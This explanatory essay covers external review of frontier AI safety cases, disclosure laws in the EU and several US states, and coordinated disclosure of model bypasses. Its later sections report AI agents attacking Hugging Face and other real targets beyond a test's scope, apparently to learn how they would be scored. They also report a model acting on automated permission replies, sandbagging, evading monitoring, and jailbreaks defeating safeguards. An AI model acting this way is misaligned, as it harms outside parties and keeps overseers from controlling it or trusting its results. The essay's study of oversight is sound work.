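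For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic tried giving a reviewer much broader access, but the reviewer was one of its own models. The Next Web reports that Claude Mythos 5 could search internal chat channels, documents and code for anything the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted. After 24 minutes, it produced a review calling the section candid and largely faithful. The review also criticized Anthropic for removing an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), when Anthropic could have described the incident more abstractly.

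Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but left the incident out. Favorable comments from a company's own model are weak evidence, especially when the model worked for only 24 minutes. The criticism is more credible because it went against the company's interest and because Anthropic could have checked it against the original before agreeing. It also gave readers a reason to think the missing passage matters, which a standard redaction notice does not.

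### What a reader has to trust

A reviewer who has read a redacted passage can tell readers what kind of material it contains, but may not be able to confirm that it is true. If METR says that a passage contains intellectual property, readers have little reason to doubt it, because METR has read the passage. But in the pilot, METR could not directly verify the effective-compute estimates, even after Anthropic told it whether Opus 4's final score on a coding test matched projections from early in training. Readers who accept the effective-compute claim on METR's word are therefore also trusting Anthropic's figures.

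Readers must also trust that Anthropic gave METR the real unredacted report. This is a fairly safe assumption, since many employees can read that report and any of them who saw a doctored copy could expose it. Readers can be less sure that the reviewer has the expertise to recognize an important passage. METR, for example, acknowledges that it lacks expertise in biology and cybersecurity, so it would presumably have trouble judging a redaction that depended on either.

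Readers have to trust the reviewer to object when a redaction is misleading. Anthropic's policy has several rules to encourage this. A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who conduct the review may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Anthropic also says reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with it and similar companies.

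Reviewers still need access under these rules, and METR says this need influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions in its assessment of the four companies. A reviewer's approval means little if it would approve almost anything. METR's complaints about two labels and one passage it thought could be partly published are minor, but they are some evidence that it read the redactions critically and was willing to disagree in public.

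## What the law requires to be disclosed, and when

Anthropic wrote its own rules on review and redaction and can rewrite them, as it did several times in 2026. It has less freedom where a law applies. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, although the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027. An outside evaluator with an adverse finding needs to know whether the law requires outside evaluation, when the developer's document is due, whether it must include the finding, who can read the full text, and what the developer may keep from the public.

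### Europe's Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone build a chemical weapon. The Act doesn't require outsiders to do any of the testing. That requirement comes from the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted to show developers one way to comply with the Act. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only this chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and could try to do so without outside testing.

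Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, with two exceptions, which the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes. A developer is exempt if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if it could not find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception makes sense for a small update to an old model, but the developer makes the comparison, so an outside test that might have shown the new model to be more dangerous may never take place. A developer that relies on the second must count the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

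The evaluators must also get enough access to do the work properly. According to the Future of Life Institute, this can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. No outside evaluator had that long with GPT-5 before its release.

The developer submits its argument in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. It must also describe how the developer decided to go ahead, including whether and how the outside evaluators' input affected the decision. The Model Report is closer to a safety case than anything the American states require.

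The developer must send the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the European market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must include the developer's reasons for accepting the risk, but need not include the outside evaluators' reports. The Office could therefore receive an evaluator's adverse report three weeks after customers start to use the model.

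The full Model Report must include any available reports from the outside evaluators. The developer doesn't have to endorse them, and the evaluators are supposed to keep control over the publication of their findings. The developer may still be able to block publication, because it has to include outside reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and an evaluator may already have signed a contract that requires the developer's approval. The requirement also covers only "available" reports, and an evaluator who runs out of time may never write one.

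The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. An adverse finding in Europe therefore has a good chance of reaching a regulator but is much less likely to reach the public.

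A developer must update the Model Report when it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for accepting the risk. For example, an evaluator might show, after the release of a hypothetical model called Larch, that tests of the model cut off half its attempts too early. If the developer's case depended on those tests, the developer would have to revise the report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of finishing it. Even without this finding, the developer would normally have to update the report every six months while Larch was among its most capable models.

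The Code also protects some evaluators who test a model after release. Signatories must give a suitable number of them free access to the model. Signatories also may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, including the developer's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the developer can't delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the finding would increase the risk. OpenAI's published contract terms, by comparison, set no deadline for approving an evaluator's text.

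### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has had several powers that could make an adverse finding much harder to ignore:

- It can demand documents and information from a developer.
- If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model for this purpose, including to its source code.
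- It can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving the Commission incorrect information is one of the grounds for a fine.

Suppose outside testers reported that Larch solved 19 of 40 hacking tasks, but the developer still gave the score as 2 in its own section. Before August 2026, the AI Office could have asked about the difference, but it could not have fined the developer for refusing to answer. Now the Office can require the records of both tests and have its own experts repeat them. These powers help most when an evaluator has found something suspicious but lacks the access to prove it.

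A developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the Model Report before releasing a model. It can send the report and release the model on the same day, so the Commission will usually be examining a finding while people are already using the model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information.

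The transparency report has to summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that let no outsiders test the model could comply by saying so. If outsiders did take part, the developer would have to disclose that, but the law doesn't require it to name them or attach what they wrote.

Whether the developer must include an adverse finding in the report depends on how its framework describes its assessments. If the framework makes outside tests part of the assessment, the developer must summarize their results. If the framework treats them as optional advice, the developer could argue that it only has to mention that they happened.

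The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This rule may be the evaluator's best protection. If Larch's developer wrote that the model "failed most of the tasks we set" and left out the 19 successes, California's attorney general could argue that the summary was misleading. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the developer might escape a penalty if it had honestly and reasonably believed that the evaluator's test was faulty.

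A large developer must also follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise of outside testing becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. This helps evaluators because a developer that skips a promised review can face a penalty. But it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to write "we may consult outside experts" instead of "we will".

Developers may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. This is somewhat narrower than Anthropic's policy, which also allows redactions to protect "other confidential business information". Developers must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the redacted information for five years. It should therefore still exist if the attorney general later investigates, but no official or outside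 reviewer automatically gets to read it.

These redaction rules matter less because the main part of the report is a summary. A developer that describes an outside test in one vague sentence has no redactions to explain. Only the rule against misleading statements would then limit that sentence.

The law counts a model as deployed only when people outside the company can use it, so employees' use alone doesn't trigger the transparency report. Instead, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. An outside finding about internal use could therefore reach the state, but in the developer's words and without the public seeing it.

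The transparency duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are almost word for word the same, including the grounds for redaction and the five years of storage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators removed the original bill's requirements that large developers hire outside auditors and report every year to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

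They did leave room to strengthen the law later. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if these would improve safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to make developers disclose outside evaluators' conclusions, though a developer might challenge a rule that went far beyond the Act's duties.

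### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The law, SB 315, otherwise follows California's closely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

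The date for transparency reports is less clear. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary from before the governor signed the bill, gives January 2028 for these too. But the Act as a whole takes effect in January 2027 and sets the 2028 date only for the framework and the audit, so on a literal reading the reports are due a year earlier than the firm says. The difference may be small in practice, because the reports' risk summaries cover assessments made under the framework, which developers don't need until 2028.

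The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports, redactions and truthful statements, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test models or decide whether they are safe. A developer could release a dangerous model and still get a good audit if it followed its framework and described the results honestly.

The audit could still reveal an adverse finding. Suppose Larch's developer received the evaluator's report of 19 successes and published a reassuring summary that omitted it. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. An auditor who compared the report with the summary could conclude that the summary was misleading, and would have to describe any material deviation from the law and the reasons for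 it.

This would probably come too late to affect the release. If Larch went on sale in February 2028 and the auditor finished in December, the developer would have 30 days to publish the audit report. Readers might learn in January 2029, eleven months after the release, that the original summary had omitted the finding.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result, but the developer can hire a different auditor the following year. It can also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect real secrets, though an auditor without copies would struggle to defend a disputed conclusion months later.

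The developer also redacts the audit report before publishing it, on the same grounds as in California, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even if these officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions, so the auditor, whom the developer pays, will usually know more than the officials who enforce the law. The Act's section on public records does mention unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

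Those officials can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A large developer must have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first penalty can't exceed about 0.2 percent of that revenue. Most developers would probably worry more about an embarrassing audit report than about the fine.

### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", and when it should lose that status. The agency must consider auditors' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Possible reasons for withdrawing the status include conflicts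 of interest and material misrepresentations in audit reports.

But SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire these organizations. Each organization must send the state an annual report on its methods and funding, but it doesn't have to reveal what it found about particular models. A developer's main incentive to hire one is that, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A favorable audit might help the developer in court, but an unfavorable one might help the person suing, which could deter some developers from commissioning an audit.

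The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The March 2026 version in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* prohibited auditors from disclosing information without authorization. Clients reasonably expect this, but such a rule prevents auditors from publishing adverse findings against a client's wishes. Both laws could make it easier to find a competent auditor for the Illinois audits, though neither adds to demand for auditors in California.

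The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The accord is still voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company also couldn't use it to avoid the Illinois audit, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own only if that rule requires audits at least as strict.

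### No right to a hearing before release

None of these rules gives an outside evaluator a right to be heard before a developer releases a model. The EU Code comes closest, because the developer must normally involve an evaluator and tell the AI Office how the evaluator's input affected the decision. But the evaluator has no right to meet the people who decide, answer the developer's reply or delay the release until the report is finished.

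After a model is released, companies that build products on it can file a complaint with the AI Office if they think its developer has broken the AI Act's rules. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Before fining a developer, the Commission must explain its preliminary findings and hear the developer's answer. An outside evaluator can send evidence to the panel or the Office, as anyone can, but has no formal right to dispute the developer's answer.

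In the American states, members of the public can report a "critical safety incident", and officials may choose whether to review the report. This will rarely help a red team, because most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but not in a test designed to provoke that behavior. An evaluator who found in a test that Larch could break into company networks would have no incident to report until somebody used it to cause serious damage.

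An outside evaluator bound by a nondisclosure agreement can have less legal protection than the developer's own staff. In Illinois, a developer may not use a contract to stop employees who work on safety incidents from telling the state about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection is for employees, so an outside evaluator with the same evidence would need protection from another source.

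| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must an outsider be involved? | Yes, with two exceptions | No, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Yes, for an annual compliance audit from 2028; not for testing models | No |
| When is the developer's document due? | By release; the full version up to 15 business days later in some cases | By release | Transparency report by release; audit report within 30 days of receiving it | No document about a model is due |
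| Must it include adverse outside findings? | Available evaluators' reports, subject to confidentiality | Only if they form part of the developer's own assessment, or if leaving them out would mislead | The same for the transparency report; the audit report must describe material breaches of the law | No |
| Who sees the full text? | The AI Office, apart from national security redactions | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | The auditor; the state normally gets a redacted audit report | Nobody gains access to a developer's documents |
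| What may the developer withhold from the public? | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards; sometimes the whole report | Trade secrets and material affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | The same as California and New York | The laws require no publication by developers |

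## Findings that arrive after release

An adverse finding that arrives after a model's release can still lead the developer to repair the model, restrict access to it, withdraw it or rewrite the safety case. Late findings are common even when a developer cooperates. METR, for instance, finished all three of its reviews of Anthropic's reports after customers had the models.

### Repair, revision, restriction and withdrawal

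Suppose the hypothetical model Larch has been on sale for two months when an outside evaluator reports a problem. The developer's best response depends on what the evaluator found.

| What the evaluator reports | A sensible response |
|---|---|
| A particular kind of request gets past Larch's safeguards | Repair the safeguards, then test them against similar requests |
| The developer's test cut attempts short, and Larch really solves 19 of 40 hacking tasks | Revise the safety case and decide whether its conclusion still holds |
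| A new add-on program makes Larch much better at break-ins | Restrict the add-on, or Larch itself, to customers the developer has checked |
| Novices can use Larch to break into realistic networks, and no repair stops them | Withdraw Larch and return customers to Alder, the older model |

The developer has to act first, because only the developer can change Larch or cut off access to it. Companies that have built products on Larch may need to turn off a feature while they wait. In Europe, the Commission can also ask for a restriction or recall, and companies that signed the EU Code may have to update their Model Report.

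A developer can withdraw a model only if it runs on the developer's own servers. OpenAI could not have recalled the downloadable gpt-oss, whatever outsiders found later. Withdrawal is easiest when there is a recent version to go back to. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, and users got the previous version back. Larch's customers could also return to Alder, but they would lose whatever Larch did better, and more of them would object the longer Larch stayed on sale.

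The developer still bears the burden of proof after release. If a finding removes the support for the claim that Larch can't help novices break into networks, the developer no longer has a safety case, even if nobody has proved that Larch is dangerous. But a developer that would have delayed a launch over such a doubt may be tempted to keep selling the model while it investigates. Continuing to sell it can be reasonable for a few days if the doubt is small and the developer restricts the riskiest uses.

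Developers can avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance what would reopen the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) lists four triggers for reassessment: an update to the model, a jump in its ability, a change in how people use it, and news of a threat. It also recommends that developers keep collecting reports of odd behavior and near misses, and specify which versions, uses and levels of ability the case covers.

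Larch's developer could promise to reassess its safety case whenever one of the case's assumptions failed. It would do so, for example, if anyone stole the weights, or if any credible outside test showed Larch solving more than 10 of the 40 tasks. An evaluator who measured 19 would then not have to argue that the result was serious enough to require a reassessment.

### Coordinated disclosure

Software companies have dealt with flaws in finished products for decades. Security researchers often use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer about a flaw first and publish after an agreed time for repair. It usually goes like this:

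1. The finder privately sends the developer a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The developer confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
3. The developer repairs the flaw before an agreed date, and ideally the finder checks the repair. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.
4. The finder publishes, so that users learn they were at risk and other developers can look for the same mistake.

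The agreed date protects the finder. If the finder can publish on that date whether or not the repair is ready, the developer can delay the finding but can't suppress it. A veto over publication would let the developer suppress it.

This process worked well for two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's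 *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, and described them publicly in September 2025.

The flaws CAISI found were partly ordinary software bugs, which engineers know how to fix. Many flaws in AI models are harder to deal with. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far vulnerability disclosure could be adapted to "bypasses", which are ways around a model's safeguards.

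A bypass, unlike a faulty line of code, may have no complete repair, because a model trained to refuse one dangerous request may still answer a slightly different one. AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Repairs still helped, as the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

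The finder and the developer therefore need to agree on what counts as repaired. For Larch, they could accept a repair if skilled testers can't find another way in within 40 hours. This is less satisfying than a fixed bug, but both sides can measure it.

A bypass may also work on several developers' models. If the finder tells only Larch's developer and then publishes, attackers can try the method on every rival model. If the finder tells ten developers, the method is more likely to leak early, and the slowest developer may delay publication. People who have downloaded an open-weight model may never install a repair.

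Publishing a finding can be dangerous even after the developer has fixed the flaw. A description of an old software bug does little harm once most people have updated. But a method of getting a model to help with a biological weapon might still work on other models, and the answers it produced would be dangerous even if the method no longer worked. An evaluator could give the method only to developers and governments, and tell the public how long the safeguards took to defeat and whether the fix held up.

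*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes to how AI flaws are reported. The first is to standardize flaw reports and set rules of conduct for the people who look for flaws. The second is for developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. The third is to build shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

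A standard report would be especially useful for AI because the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A developer trying to reproduce a flaw needs to know the exact version of the model and how many attempts the finder made. Legal protection would help researchers who now have to choose between breaking a company's terms of use and joining a private program that forbids publication. The shared infrastructure is the most ambitious proposal and the riskiest, because whoever ran it would hold a large collection of working attacks. The operator could reduce that risk by storing only a general description of each flaw and putting the finder in direct contact with each developer.

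### Six outsiders review DeepMind's safety case

A flaw in a published argument is much easier to disclose than a bypass, because nobody can use the flaw to attack a computer. Barrett and colleagues looked for such flaws in a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

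DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were both as stealthy as the most skilled humans and situationally aware, meaning that it understood what it was and its circumstances. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of these abilities, so DeepMind concluded that it lacked at least one of them.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They worked from public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid simply adopting each other's opinions. Two of them then checked every step of the argument, each taking one part and criticizing the other's work. The team also worked out for itself how the model could cause harm and wrote three "counter-cases". These argue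 only that DeepMind had not justified deployment, whereas a risk case would try to prove that the model was dangerous.

The reviewers found the main claim too vague to assess. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

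The reviewers also disputed the premise that a model needs exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. In reply, the reviewers cited two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

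Neither accident quite refutes DeepMind's premise, because nobody was trying to avoid detection and Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change can pass a company's normal checks and do enormous damage. A hostile model might therefore need to hide only one change, which takes much less skill than deceiving its supervisors for months.

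DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself, but employees would use it with other software that gives it memory, tools and information about its surroundings. The reviewers listed 11 components of such a system, including the people who supervise it, and noted that the tests covered only one. The other software could give the model information it would not have inferred alone, or let it combine many harmless-looking steps into a harmful plan. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show the tested abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in actual use.

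The other two counter-cases concerned human oversight and how DeepMind developed the model. An AI system can produce more work than people can carefully check, and supervisors may start to trust it too much. Like Feakins and colleagues, the reviewers argued that tests of a finished product are not enough without evidence that the company designed and managed the system safely.

How damaging these criticisms are depends partly on what DeepMind used the safety case for, which the reviewers could not establish. DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro but elsewhere called its approach to this risk exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only a research exercise, DeepMind had less reason to publish a full analysis of every hazard, but the objection to the premise about stealth would still apply.

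The reviewers recommended that a developer give outsiders the following information:

- The decision that the safety case supports, and which risks other safety cases cover.
- A definition of the harm, and a justification for the acceptable level of risk.
- A description of the whole system, who will use it, and how people will supervise it.
- How long the case applies, and what behavior would invalidate it.
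- The underlying analysis of hazards, and the developer's own view of the weakest parts of the argument.

If some evidence has to stay secret, they want the developer to disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

The main text of the review doesn't include a reply from DeepMind to any of the objections, so readers can't tell which ones DeepMind accepts or whether it could answer some of them with unpublished documents.

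Because the reviewers lacked access, they spent much of their time reconstructing the system and its hazards, and could not know whether DeepMind had already done the same work privately. Many of the problems were obvious on first reading. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before continuing. They also had no way to discover the kind of error that METR exposed at Anthropic by asking about training.

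In return, nobody could veto the review or persuade the reviewers to drop an objection before publication. They could start by assuming the model was unsafe and try to prove it, which they consider a good way to counter a developer's bias toward its own conclusion. They also formed their own view of the dangers instead of working through a list from DeepMind. METR's review of automated research at Anthropic showed that reviewers with access can still make this kind of criticism, but METR had to accept a possible veto in exchange for that access.

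The review also came too late to have much chance of affecting this safety case, though it could improve the next one. DeepMind had intended the safety case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for about four months, but the reviewers finished in April 2026, almost a year after it appeared. They recognized that harsh reviews could discourage developers from publishing their arguments, and praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its reasoning.

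### The Hugging Face attack and the release of Astra

Outsiders published two sets of findings about OpenAI's models shortly before and after the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Both concerned AI agents that attacked targets outside the limits of a security test.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data |
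| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 4 August | AISI discloses a separate incident during its own tests |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra and publishes its system card, with a summary of AISI's findings |
| 9 September | OpenAI revises the card's discussion of alignment |
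| 28 September | AISI publishes its own account of its findings on Astra |

Hugging Face announced the attack on it four days before OpenAI worked out who was responsible, a departure from the normal order of coordinated disclosure. The detailed reports came 41 days after the announcement. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

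OpenAI therefore knew about the attack for more than six weeks before it released Astra, and the outside reports appeared eight days before the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the attack to earlier models and describes what the company changed. OpenAI first tightened its controls on training and testing. When it realized that Astra might reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, it added encryption for saved versions of the model, monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task, and a behavioral test that the model must pass before employees use it. It paused internal work that did not meet the new rules.

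OpenAI also extended this monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, so the attack did change its argument for releasing a model to the public. But the new monitoring had a serious weakness, because Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its step-by-step reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes carry out simulated sabotage unnoticed, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reported. OpenAI answered that it relied mainly on Astra's good behavior and treated monitoring as additional protection.

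The evidence for that good behavior included a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48 percent of cases without the safeguards that customers get, and that Astra never did. The test shows that OpenAI had taken the incident seriously, but the results are weaker evidence about situations that differ from it.

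In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on several models and found that in 10 of those runs, agents had acted against real people or organizations on the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unauthorized actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It then worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI noted in its own account of the incident that nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the internet.

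AISI tested Astra on a simulated internet so that the model could not harm anyone. It gave Astra difficult security exercises and checked whether the model attacked software outside the exercises. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply, including in cases where its reasoning showed that it had recognized the reply as automated.

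OpenAI almost certainly had these results before the release, because the system card includes them and none of the later changes OpenAI lists added them. AISI's post of 28 September gave a fuller account of findings that OpenAI already knew and had partly disclosed 25 days earlier.

The later publication still contained important news. Astra completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The system card's summary of AISI's work had no comparison with older models. (AISI was still running experiments when the card appeared, which may explain why 29.2 percent is so much higher than the card's 12 percent.)

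OpenAI had claimed that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. AISI's comparison of the two suggests the opposite, but doesn't settle the question. Sol may have completed fewer attacks because it was less capable. Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and might behave differently if it thought they were real. AISI had also switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, so its result doesn't show what would happen with OpenAI's normal safeguards.

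Other outsiders also had reservations about the favorable results. Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days. It found that Astra falsified data much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not regard low rates of bad behavior as substantial evidence either way. OpenAI published this warning in the card. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raised a similar objection to the company's own test, calling the setup contrived and easy for the model to recognize.

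OpenAI kept its main conclusion but became more cautious about the evidence. In its 9 September revision, it explained how its tests related to Astra's training and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It did not say whether outside criticism had prompted the change. The changes it lists up to 29 September do not address AISI's comparison with Sol. A developer with a full safety case would have had to explain why its own comparison deserved more weight than AISI's.

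The same kind of behavior may have had more influence on OpenAI's next decision. In late September it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked that decision to the problem AISI had found. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in OpenAI's internal tests. If so, OpenAI itself found the problem before customers depended on the model.

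AISI published again on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. With their safeguards disabled, both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, as reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

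OpenAI can strengthen those safeguards but can't repair the networks that such a model might attack, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their own defenses. The Centre also cautioned that no human security team responded to the attack in AISI's simulation, so the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization.

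## Whether the order of presentation changes the judgment

The people who decide on a release usually read the developer's argument before any objection to it. At Anthropic, the two executives who decide approve a risk report before a formal external reviewer receives it. Experiments on mock jurors, auditors and others show that the order in which people see evidence sometimes changes their judgment, though not always in favor of the side presented first.

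### Anchoring, recency and confirmation

Suppose an executive reads a safety case reporting that a model called Larch solved 2 of 40 hacking tasks. A week later she reads an outside evaluator's report that the correct score is 19.

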